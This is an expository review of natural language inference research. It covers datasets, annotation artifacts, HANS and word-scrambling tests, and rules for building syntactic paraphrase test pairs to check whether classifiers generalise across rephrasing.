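# Testing whether natural language inference models generalise across syntactic paraphrase

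## The inference task and what counts as a syntactic paraphrase

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives a premise and a hypothesis, assumes the premise is true, and assigns the hypothesis one of three labels. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis is then true, *contradiction* that it is false, and *neutral* that the premise does not determine which. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is labelled entailment and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is labelled contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because the dogs could be adults or could be running for another reason.

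Researchers use the task to test language understanding because the right label depends almost entirely on what the two sentences mean, so it should not depend on how they are phrased. If a system labels a sentence about "the woman's dog" as entailed by a premise, it should give the same label when the phrase is "the dog of the woman". Testing whether systems behave this way requires deciding carefully what counts as the same meaning.

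### Datasets and classifiers

The example with the dogs comes from the instructions to the people who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). The premises come from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 photo captions. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw captions without the photos and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs, spread almost evenly over the labels.

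Telling workers that both sentences describe the same unseen photo mostly settles whether the sentences are about the same event. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, one sentence reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other a boat sinking in the Atlantic, and they contradict each other only if they are about the same sinking. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers also chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the official, or gold, label. Of these pairs, 98% received a gold label, but all five votes agreed for only 58%, and agreement was weakest on neutral pairs. So people disagree about a fair number of SNLI pairs even in their original wording.

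Three other sources of data come up often:

- **MultiNLI.** Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the SNLI procedure with premises from ten genres of speech and writing and collected 433,000 pairs, because photo captions rarely involve time, belief or possibility.
- **RTE.** The older Recognizing Textual Entailment sets, which began with PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* (2005), are small and have two labels, one for entailment and one for everything else.
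- **ANLI.** Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, asked people to write hypotheses that a strong current model would get wrong, had others confirm the labels, and repeated this against stronger models for three rounds.

"RTE" also names the task itself, and Poliak (2020) notes in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* that many papers use it as a synonym for NLI.

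A classifier for this task converts the two sentences into numbers and uses them to compute a score for each label. A *bag-of-words* model represents a sentence as the sum or average of its word vectors, which discards word order. A *recurrent* model, such as an LSTM, processes the words one at a time and updates a running state, so word order can affect the result. A *BERT-type* model processes the premise and hypothesis together, so each word's representation can depend on every other word in both sentences.

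BERT-type models learn in two stages. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first pre-trained their model on books and Wikipedia, partly by having it predict hidden words. They then added one output layer and trained all the parameters on labelled examples of a particular task. This second stage is called fine-tuning, and doing it with NLI pairs produces a fine-tuned NLI classifier. Large language models can skip the second stage. In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 to label each pair without fine-tuning it.

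Bowman and colleagues measured 75.3% accuracy on SNLI's test pairs for a sum of word vectors and 77.6% for an LSTM. Only the LSTM has access to word order, and the gap of about two points suggests that models can label many of these pairs using lexical shortcuts, which are cues in the words alone that predict the label. Later models did much better, and the highest score on the Stanford NLP Group's page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* is 93.1%, from a 2021 system that uses RoBERTa, a successor of BERT.

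### Three kinds of rewrite

To test whether a classifier's answers depend on phrasing, a researcher starts from an existing premise and hypothesis, the seed pair, and rewrites one or both sentences. A *syntactic paraphrase* is a rewrite that changes the grammatical construction but keeps the meaning and the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). It may add or drop small grammatical words such as "was", "by" and "of". For example, "holds a cup up" is a syntactic paraphrase of "holds up a cup". *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) introduces paraphrase with a pair that also fits this definition: "Wonderworks Ltd. constructed the new bridge" and "The new bridge was constructed by Wonderworks Ltd."

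Synonym replacement, by contrast, keeps the construction and changes a content word, as when "Google bought YouTube" becomes "Google acquired YouTube". A *free paraphrase* may change both. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected thousands of free paraphrases from people. One writer turned "Both men are adjusting their wheels as they walk" into "As they stride along, both men are changing the settings on their wheels." If a model's answer changes between these two sentences, the cause could be the fronted clause, the word "stride", the longer phrase for "adjusting", or some combination.

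In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of three benchmarks (none of them NLI), once by swapping in synonyms and once by restructuring sentences with the words kept. On average across 23 language models, the synonyms lowered scores more. Mixing the two kinds of rewrite would have hidden this difference, which is the main reason for keeping lexical and syntactic paraphrase apart. Their example item also shows how hard it is to change words without changing meaning. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the synonym version changed the correct answer from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the first is the established name of Maslow's theory, so some of the drop in scores may come from rewrites that lost part of the meaning. The restructured version left the answer options untouched.

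The boundaries of syntactic paraphrase are partly conventional. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) list 25 operations that produce paraphrases. They treat the change from "'s" to "of" as synonym substitution, because they classify operations by which words change. This change is syntactic under the definition above, because it keeps both nouns and reverses their order.

Keeping the content words does not guarantee that the meaning stays the same, either. Bhagat and Hovy describe switching between active and passive voice as often the most strictly meaning-preserving change. Yet when they applied each operation to ten sentences and asked two annotators whether the results were paraphrases, the switch of voice scored 85%, below the 95% for synonyms. Ten sentences are far too few to rank the operations, but the result is a reason to check that syntactic rewrites preserve meaning.

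### Why an equivalent sentence keeps the label

Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis define two sentences as paraphrases if each entails the other, given the background knowledge that speakers share. Here P is the premise, H is the original hypothesis and H′ is its rewrite. P ⊨ H means that, given this background knowledge, H is true whenever P is true. If H and H′ are paraphrases in this strict sense, then H ⊨ H′ and H′ ⊨ H. For example, H could be "The woman's dog is asleep" and H′ "The dog of the woman is asleep".

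Suppose first that the label is entailment, as with the premise "The woman's dog is sleeping on the rug." Then P ⊨ H, and since H ⊨ H′, it follows that P ⊨ H′.

For the contradiction case, let the premise P be "The woman's dog is chasing a ball." No situation makes both P and H true. Since H′ ⊨ H, any situation that made P and H′ true would also make H true, so no such situation exists. P therefore contradicts H′ too.

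If a hypothesis H is neutral with respect to a premise P, such as "The woman's dog is lying on the rug", then P and H can both be true, but P can also be true while H is false. The paraphrase H′ is true in exactly the situations where H is. P therefore does not contradict H′, because both can be true, and does not entail it, because P can be true while H′ is false.

The same reasoning covers a rewritten premise, since P and P′ are also true in the same situations.

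An entailment label is sure to survive the rewrite if H entails H′, and a contradiction label if H′ entails H, but a neutral label generally requires both. A rewrite that weakens the hypothesis therefore does no harm to entailed pairs but may change the correct label of others. For example, weakening "The dogs are sitting on a couch" to "The dogs are somewhere" turns a contradiction of the premise about running dogs into an entailment. A researcher who checks rewrites only on entailed pairs could miss this. Part of the problem is also invisible with RTE's two labels, because a pair that changes from contradiction to neutral is still labelled "not entailed".

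The discussion above treats the labels as claims about logic, but the annotators did not apply a strict logical standard. SNLI's workers relied on a caption and what they knew about the world. Under the guidelines in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo et al., 2007), a very probable inference counts as an entailment even when it is not certain.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, asked people to rate how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise, for about 61,000 SNLI pairs. The ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100%, varied widely even among pairs with the same label. For the premise "A man is singing into a microphone", the neutral hypothesis "A man performs a song" scored 95%, while another neutral hypothesis, in which the man sings the national anthem at a crowded stadium, scored 0.6%. A pair labelled entailment,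 with a boy hitting a ball with a bat as the premise and a kid playing in a baseball game as the hypothesis, scored 78%, so people can judge a neutral hypothesis more likely than an entailed one.

Interpreting the labels in terms of likelihood makes no difference for exact equivalents, because two sentences that are true in the same situations are equally likely given any premise. With near-equivalents, a small difference in meaning slightly changes the likelihood, which may be enough to change the label if the pair is near the border between two. When Verma and colleagues paraphrased RTE pairs, crowd workers approved every rewritten sentence as similar in meaning to the original, but a manual check found that the old label might no longer be appropriate for 52 of 1,178 pairs, about 4%. A model had produced the rewrites, and the researchers had discarded those that shared too many words with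 the original. The rate is probably lower for strict syntactic paraphrases, though not necessarily zero.

Strictly, a test needs only rewrites that leave the correct answer unchanged, which are called *label-preserving*. Equivalent rewrites meet this requirement, but Srikanth and colleagues use a looser standard, under which a rewrite must keep the correct label, must not contradict the rest of the problem, and must fit the situation that the original describes. In their version of the task, a further sentence makes a hypothesis more or less believable. One hypothesis is that it is okay to cancel a job interview, and the further sentence is "You are too lazy to get out of bed." They accept "You lack the motivation to leave the comfort of your bed" as a rewrite, although laziness and lack of motivation are not quite the same. They reject a version in which the person feels sick, presumably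 because sickness is a reasonable excuse for cancelling. The looser standard allows far more variety, but someone has to judge each rewrite within its own problem.

### Two opposite failures

A classifier can mishandle syntax by changing its answer when the meaning has stayed the same, or by keeping its answer when the meaning has changed. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) includes an example that fits the second case. "The president gave a speech" and "The president was given a speech" share all their content words and look like an ordinary change from active to passive, but the president speaks in the first and listens in the second. A classifier that ignores this difference will appear stable despite its error.

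Bowman and colleagues found errors of this sort in every model they trained on SNLI. In one pair, the premise is a passive sentence about a man in padded arm protection being bitten by a German shepherd, and the hypothesis is "A man bit a dog." All the models classified this pair as entailment. They also misclassified a pair in which the premise describes a woman preparing ingredients for a bowl of soup and the hypothesis is "A soup bowl prepares a woman."

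A model can label paraphrases consistently and still miss differences in meaning. A bag-of-words classifier that uses only the sum of a sentence's word vectors must give "holds up a cup" and "holds a cup up" the same label, because they contain the same words. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish "The dog bit the man" from "The man bit the dog". Even a program that always answers "neutral" would pass a test of consistency across paraphrases.

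Verma and colleagues treat robustness to paraphrase as necessary but not sufficient for language understanding. A stable answer is informative only if the classifier also labels the seed pairs correctly and changes its answer when a similar-looking change in syntax alters who did what to whom.

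## Why a high benchmark score does not show that a model handles syntax

In *Syntax-based Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Qiu and Huang (2016) reported that a network built around parse trees beat a similar network that treated sentences as strings of words, and concluded that it had learned some syntactic paraphrases. Their network used attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to the parts of one sentence that matter most for each part of the other. Those parts are usually single positions in a string of words, but Liu and colleagues parsed both sentences so that the network could compare whole phrases. It could then align "autumn" in one sentence with "fallen leaves" in the other.

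The better of their two tree models scored 84.1% on SNLI's test pairs, against 82.0% for the sequence model they trained for comparison. For a few phrases from the test set, they then listed the other phrases to which the tree model gave the most similar vectors. The list for "person's" included "of a person", and the list for "holding his cup up" included "holding up a white plastic cup". From this they inferred that the model could learn the possessive rule and verb particle shift, in which a word like "up" moves to the other side of the object.

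The two-point gain shrinks to 0.6 points when measured against the 83.5% that the sequence-attention model's original designers published, which the same results table also lists. Each gap is a difference in average accuracy over nearly 10,000 test pairs, so neither is evidence about possessives or particles in particular. Two points amount to about 200 pairs, and Liu and colleagues did not report which pairs these were or how many involved either construction.

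Liu and colleagues also showed neighbours for only four phrases and did not count how often the pattern held across the test set. The neighbours share words with the original phrase, so a model with no access to word order could produce similar lists. Some neighbours of "holding his cup up", such as "with a beer in his hand" and "holds up a playing card", are not paraphrases of it. Among whole sentences, the model placed "three puppies are snuggling with their mother by the fire" close to "a golden retriever nurses puppies". Liu and colleagues counted this as a syntactic paraphrase, but puppies can snuggle without nursing. The vectors seem to reflect a phrase's topic at least as much as its grammar.

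The model may still have learned both rules, but only a direct test on rewritten pairs could show this. The SNLI score is not enough evidence, because a model can achieve much of it without using syntax.

### Labels that the hypothesis gives away

Classifiers can predict many labels correctly without seeing the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, a simple text classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, on SNLI hypotheses alone. It reached 67.0% accuracy on the test set, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, the hypothesis-only model reached 53.9% on test pairs from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on pairs from other genres, where the most common label gives about 35%.

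These cues come from the way people wrote the hypotheses. Workers who had to produce three sentences per caption fell back on a few habits:

- For entailment they replaced specific words with general ones, so "animal", "outdoors" and "instrument" became signs of entailment.
- For neutral pairs they added a detail or a reason, which made "tall" and "because" informative.
- For contradiction they used "nobody" and "no", or put the people in the caption to sleep. "Cat" also signals contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

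Some of this may come from the instructions, which showed every worker an example about two running dogs with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis. Length is also a cue. Neutral hypotheses have a median length of nine words, counting punctuation marks as words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) found the same thing independently in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, using an LSTM-based classifier that reached 69.0% on SNLI. In the hypotheses they analysed, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping" were in contradictions. Across SNLI and nine other datasets, the hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people had been asked to write the hypotheses.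 The model did no better than this baseline on three of the five datasets in which people had only judged ready-made pairs.

An accuracy of 67% means that a system can get two thirds of SNLI right without comparing the sentences, and so without working out how the grammar of one relates to that of the other. The share of hypotheses that contain a giveaway may be smaller than two thirds, since guessing already gets a third of the labels right.

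The problem remains when a language model writes the hypotheses. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI hypotheses and 88% on hypotheses generated by GPT-4. The GPT-4 hypotheses seem to contain some of the same patterns as those written by crowd workers, in a stronger form.

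### Whether models that see both sentences use these cues

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test set into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had not. They tested three strong models that take both sentences as input. The best, DIIN, scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

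The numbers do not support a conclusion that strong. The hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons, and 72.7% is far more than a model could get from the hypothesis cues that failed on those pairs. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) make the general objection in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. A hypothesis-only model shows that the data contain a cue, but a different model that sees both sentences may still use the premise.

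To test this, they took SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, the girl walks an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, she sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and be wrong every time.

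RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI, labelled about 73% of the 300 edited pairs correctly, so it clearly used the premise. But it had scored 91% on the normal test set, and its accuracy varied with the kind of edit. It was right on 90% of the pairs whose label changed from contradiction to entailment, but on only 42% of those that changed from neutral to entailment. With only 50 pairs of each kind, these figures are rough, but the 42% suggests that the model still relied heavily on the hypothesis in some cases.

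Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea and got more mixed results. They took pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced the premise with a random one from the same dataset. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so the model should switch to neutral. Twelve models trained on MultiNLI changed their answer in only 47% to 82% of cases. On RTE, the models they could score changed it in at least 97% of cases. How much a model relies on the hypothesis therefore seems to depend a good deal on the training data.

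SNLI has no comparable figure. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 SNLI pairs with swapped premises and found that neutral was the right label for only 70%, because many captions mention a man or a woman who could be the same person in both sentences.

They also retrained the T5-large model with mismatched premises added to the training data. It then changed its answer in 99.7% of cases, up from 71.5%, while its MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 89.3%. Two models with the same benchmark score can therefore differ greatly in how much they use the premise.

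A dataset can still be flawed even if a hypothesis-only model fails on it. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built versions of SNLI with a code word in each sentence, so that the two words together determine the label but neither does alone. A model that sees both sentences can score 100% without understanding anything, but the code is no help to a model that sees only one.

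Real SNLI pairs contain weaker cues of this sort. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the pairs it had previously got wrong. In one of these pairs, the extra word was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying." The label is contradiction, presumably because children in captions that mention a camera tend to be smiling at it.

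Models given both sentences do respond to such word pairs. In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (2018), Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel took contradictory sentence pairs with one word of an antonym pair in each sentence, such as "sunset" in the premise and "sunrise" in the hypothesis, and swapped the two words, which leaves the sentences contradictory. ESIM, an LSTM-based model with attention, classified 93% of the swapped examples correctly overall, but only 68% of those where the swapped word pair did not appear mainly in contradictions in the training data.

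Models trained on both sentences do use the premise, though less consistently than their scores suggest. But a model can use the premise's words without using its syntax. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model could do almost perfectly on their test by checking only how many words the two sentences share, since randomly paired sentences share few.

### HANS: the same words in a different arrangement

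McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for this kind of word matching directly. They suspected that models trained on ordinary NLI data follow one or more of three rules of thumb:

- **Lexical overlap.** The premise entails any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. This wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor."
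- **Subsequence.** The premise entails any unbroken stretch of its own words. This wrongly predicts that "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced."
- **Constituent.** The premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree. This wrongly predicts that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept."

Each rule is a special case of the one before it, and all three work well on the training data. MultiNLI's training set has 2,419 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and 2,158 of them are labelled entailment. Similarly, in SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, according to Gururangan and colleagues.

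McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), containing pairs on which the rules give the right answer and pairs on which the rules give the wrong one. For each rule, they wrote five templates of each kind, using patterns such as "The [noun] who the [noun] [verb] [verb] the [noun]", and generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model could not reject "The doctor paid the actor" for being odd, and used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant construction. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these pairs.

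They trained four models on MultiNLI: Decomposable Attention, which has no information about word order; ESIM, which processes words in sequence; SPINN, which combines phrases along a parse tree; and BERT. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on relative clauses and passives, where guessing would give 50%.

| Premise → hypothesis | Entailed? | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
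|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete who the judges saw called the manager. → The judges saw the athlete. | yes | 97 | 95 | 88 | 98 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | no | 4 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. → The senator saw the actor. | no | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | yes | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
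| The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The passives matter most for paraphrase testing. In the fourth row, the hypothesis is a syntactic paraphrase of the premise, and three of the four models got every such pair right. The last row shows that these models answered "entailment" whether or not the nouns were swapped, so correct answers on the paraphrase pairs alone do not show that a model understands the passive.

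SPINN's results are also relevant to the claim about tree attention, because they show that giving a network the syntactic structure does not ensure that it uses the structure to choose a label. SPINN received a parse of every sentence and did somewhat better than the other models on the subsequence pairs, but it got none of the reversed passives right.

People do not make the same mistakes as the models. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers averaged 76%, after McCoy and colleagues excluded everyone who failed simple control questions, and they did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%). Some of the sentences are therefore hard to read, but difficulty alone would not explain why nearly all the models' errors are in one direction.

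The artificial sentences do not seem to be the main cause either. *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models* (Nie, Wang and Bansal, 2018) used real SNLI captions as premises and made each hypothesis by swapping the subject and object. Human judges labelled 84% of a sample as contradictions, but seven models trained on SNLI each labelled between 85% and 99.7% of the 971 pairs as entailment.

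McCoy and colleagues think the failures come more from the training data than from the design of the networks. In other tests, the same version of BERT could tell subjects from objects, which suggests that it had the information but had not learned to apply it to inference. Retraining with HANS-like pairs added to the data raised the scores sharply.

HANS shows less about ordinary benchmark scores. Accuracy near zero, where guessing gives 50%, is strong evidence that the models follow something like the overlap rule when every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise. But such pairs make up only about 0.6% of MultiNLI's training set. If the test set is similar, the strict rule can account for very little of a model's score. A looser rule, under which a model is more likely to predict entailment when more words overlap, could account for more, but HANS does not measure that.

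### Natural pairs on which the words mislead

Nie and colleagues looked for a test that would cover more than a few constructions because they had found that a model trained on one kind of rearrangement does not necessarily handle another. After training on pairs with swapped subjects and objects, ESIM classified 99% of such pairs correctly, but only 6.5% of pairs in which an adjective had moved from one noun to another.

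Their solution was to search existing datasets for pairs that the words alone get wrong. They first trained a simple classifier whose only inputs were the content words of the premise, the content words of the hypothesis, and every combination of one word from each. For each pair x it gives a probability p(c | x) to each label c. The *lexically misleading score* of a pair with correct label c* is the highest probability that the classifier gives to a wrong label:

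LMS(x, c*) = max p(c | x), over all labels c ≠ c*

A score of 0.9 means that the words strongly suggest a wrong answer. Nie and colleagues kept the pairs with a score of at least 0.7, which left 999 from SNLI's development set. They required a high score, not just a wrong answer, because a classifier with low confidence may not have learned the words well enough.

The score can also show that a pair is easier than it looks. "We can't not go to sleep" entails "We have to go to sleep", and recognising this seems to require handling a double negation. But the pair scores only 0.24, which means the word-based classifier gives the correct label a probability above one half. A model could therefore get this pair right without handling the negation.

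The table shows accuracy on SNLI in percent. Nie and colleagues estimated human accuracy by comparing one annotator's label with the official one.

| Model | All development pairs | Misleading pairs (score ≥ 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.2 | 55.3 |
| ESIM with a parse tree instead of a sequence | 88.1 | 57.5 |
| ESIM trained on shuffled words | 86.8 | 45.5 |
| ESIM without its recurrent layers | 82.4 | 40.5 |
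| Most common label | 33.8 | 43.3 |
| Human | 88.3 | 80.8 |

Shuffling the words of every training sentence gave ESIM almost no chance to learn from word order, yet lowered its score on the full set by only 1.4 points. On the misleading pairs, its score fell by almost ten points, to barely above that of always guessing the most common label. This is probably the clearest demonstration that a normal SNLI score is a poor measure of how much a model uses word order.

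The results also give some support to the idea behind tree attention. The tree version of ESIM matched the sequence version on the full set and scored 2.2 points higher on the misleading pairs. But that difference is about 22 pairs, and both versions were still far below human accuracy.

The misleading pairs test more than syntax. One requires knowing that someone who is "not standing" may be "sitting", which involves word meaning as well as negation. Selecting pairs that a classifier gets confidently wrong also selects some with bad labels, which may be why human accuracy falls too. Nie and colleagues describe the data as sparse and noisy, and recommend using the test to analyse models rather than rank them.

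### Scrambled word order

Shuffling the training data shows what a model can learn without word order. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) instead trained models on normal sentences and scrambled the test pairs. They made 100 versions of each pair, reordering both sentences so that no word kept its original place. One hypothesis, "There are boats close to bars and restaurants", became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats". RoBERTa still labelled the pair as entailment.

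*UnNatural Language Inference* reports in its abstract that for 98.7% of MultiNLI pairs, at least one of the 100 scrambled versions received the correct label, compared with RoBERTa's normal accuracy of 90.6%. This is weak evidence, because a program that chose among the three labels at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts, and so would score close to 100% on this measure.

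A better figure is the average share of scrambled versions that a model labels correctly, counting only pairs it labelled correctly in their normal order. For RoBERTa this was 70.7% on MultiNLI and about 76% on SNLI. Random guessing would give 33%, and a pure bag-of-words model would give 100%. RoBERTa could usually recover the label from scrambled sentences, but word order still affected its answer in a fair number of cases. InferSent, an older LSTM-based model, was closer to a bag of words, at 84.2% on MultiNLI.

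Sinha and colleagues also asked two experts to label 200 scrambled pairs. The experts got 58% and 38% right. The sample contained only pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, so the comparison with RoBERTa is not fair, but the scores do show that people find the task hard.

A model that can label scrambled sentences correctly may still use syntax in normal ones. It may rely on word order when the order makes sense and on the words alone when it does not. It is safer to conclude that the words alone are enough to find the label for many pairs in the benchmark, so a correct answer is not evidence that the model analysed the sentence.

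Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled pairs while learning the normal ones as before. Compared with ordinary training, this reduced the share of MultiNLI pairs with at least one correctly labelled scramble from 98.4% to 32.8%, while normal accuracy went from 90.5% to 90.8%. The two models therefore had nearly the same benchmark score even though they handled scrambled pairs very differently. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) reports that the NLI accuracy of BERT-type models stayed the same when groups of neighbouring words changed places.

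### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Most of these results are several years old and describe models that are now far from the state of the art. Recent measurements of the same shortcuts are scattered, and some reuse the old models. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, includes a normally trained BERT model that scores 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% (with a spread of about ten points either way) on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. This confirms the 2019 finding for BERT but is not evidence about newer systems. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) applies HANS to a larger language model, Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on MultiNLI.

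Word overlap can still be a useful cue for guessing the labels in a new dataset. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tests a rule that uses only word overlap. The rule guesses entailment for the pairs with the most overlap, contradiction for the middle range and neutral for the least. Before the dataset was filtered, the rule reached an F1 score of 57%, where F1 combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of cases found. It reached 54% on the standard version and 40% on a version restricted to hard examples. HANS does not measure this looser overlap cue. These scores do not show whether models trained on the dataset depend on the cue.

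*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested prompted language models, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on inference pairs that involve metaphor, and found that accuracy tended to be lower where premise and hypothesis had less overlap. It measured overlap by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence into the other. But edit distance also grows with sentence length and reordering, and longer sentences also went with lower accuracy. The drop could therefore come from unfamiliar words, longer sentences or different syntax, and only rewrites that change one of these at a time can separate them.

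## Choosing the rewrites: possessives, particle shifts, relative clauses and others

A rewrite can isolate syntax only if it changes one construction, stays grammatical and keeps the correct label the same. Almost no grammatical rule does all three for every sentence. "The woman's dog" can become "the dog of the woman", but "the girl's drawing" cannot safely become "the drawing of the girl", which describes a picture that shows her. A test therefore needs a list of constructions and the conditions under which each can be rewritten.

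The seven constructions below all suit SNLI-style captions, and each rule can run in either direction.

| Construction | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possessive | X's Y ↔ the Y of X | the woman's dog ↔ the dog of the woman |
| Particle shift | verb + particle + object ↔ verb + object + particle | holds up a cup ↔ holds a cup up |
| Relative clause | noun + "who is" + phrase ↔ noun + phrase | a man who is wearing a hat ↔ a man wearing a hat |
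| Adjective to relative clause | adjective + noun ↔ noun + "that is" + adjective | a red rose ↔ a rose that is red |
| Passive | X verbs Y ↔ Y is verbed by X | A dog is chasing the ball ↔ The ball is being chased by a dog |
| It-cleft | X verbs Y ↔ it is X that verbs Y | A dog is chasing the ball ↔ It is a dog that is chasing the ball |
| Dative alternation | gives Y to X ↔ gives X Y | gives a bone to the dog ↔ gives the dog a bone |

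Ganitkevitch, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2011) list several of these rules in a table in *Learning Sentential Paraphrases from Bilingual Parallel Corpora for Text-to-Text Generation*. Their program extracted the rules from English texts with translations, treating two English patterns as paraphrases if they translate the same foreign pattern. The patterns contain slots, for instance for any noun phrase, so one rule can cover many sentences. The rules in the table are hand-picked examples with no accuracy figures, and some need conditions that the slots do not express.

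### Possessives and of-phrases

Replacing "'s" with "of" can change a label, because "'s" can express many relations between two nouns and shares only some of them with "of". "John's picture" may be a picture that John owns, took or appears in, while "the picture of John" normally means that he appears in it. The premise "A boy is holding the girl's drawing of a house" therefore entails "A boy is holding the girl's drawing" but not "A boy is holding the drawing of the girl".

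One of the two possessive rules in the table by Ganitkevitch and colleagues can change a sentence's meaning. It would pair "the cakes made by students" with "the students' cakes", but students can also own cakes that they bought. Replacing "made by" with the possessive loses information, and the reverse adds a claim the original sentence may not support. Their other rule, which pairs phrases such as "the capital of the Netherlands" and "the Netherlands' capital", is closer to a true equivalence.

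The rule is safest for ownership, family relations and parts of a whole, as in "the boy's sister" or "the roof of the house". Changing "of" to "'s" needs more care, because many of-phrases don't express possession. Captions often mention "a group of men" or "a cup of coffee", and neither "the men's group" nor "the coffee's cup" means the same thing. The rewrite also has to use the right articles, so "a woman's dog" corresponds to "the dog of a woman" rather than the unnatural "a dog of a woman".

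Even a valid rewrite can sound unusual. English speakers tend to prefer "'s" for short phrases that name people, and "of" for objects and for long phrases such as "the dog of the woman in the blue coat". If a model gets "the dog of the woman" wrong, the cause could be the rarity of the phrase rather than difficulty with possessives. Including some pairs in which the of-phrase sounds more natural would help distinguish these two causes.

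### Particle shift

A particle such as "up" in "holds up a cup" belongs with the verb, but whether it can move depends on the object. If the object is a pronoun, the particle has to come after it, as in "holds it up" rather than "holds up it". If the object is very long, the particle reads better before it, since "holds a cup that he bought at the market up" is hard to read.

The same short words can also be prepositions, which cannot move after the noun phrase. "A boy runs up the hill" cannot become "A boy runs the hill up." One test is to move the word and the noun phrase to the front together. "Up the hill runs a boy" is acceptable, if old-fashioned, but "Up a cup holds a man" is not, so "up" is a preposition in "runs up the hill" and a particle in "holds up a cup."

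A wrong particle shift usually produces an ungrammatical sentence, which is easy to spot, but sometimes it produces a grammatical sentence with a different meaning. To "see through a plan" is to notice the deception in it, while to "see a plan through" is to complete it. Similarly, "The dog turned on the man" means that the dog attacked him, while "The dog turned the man on" means that it aroused him.

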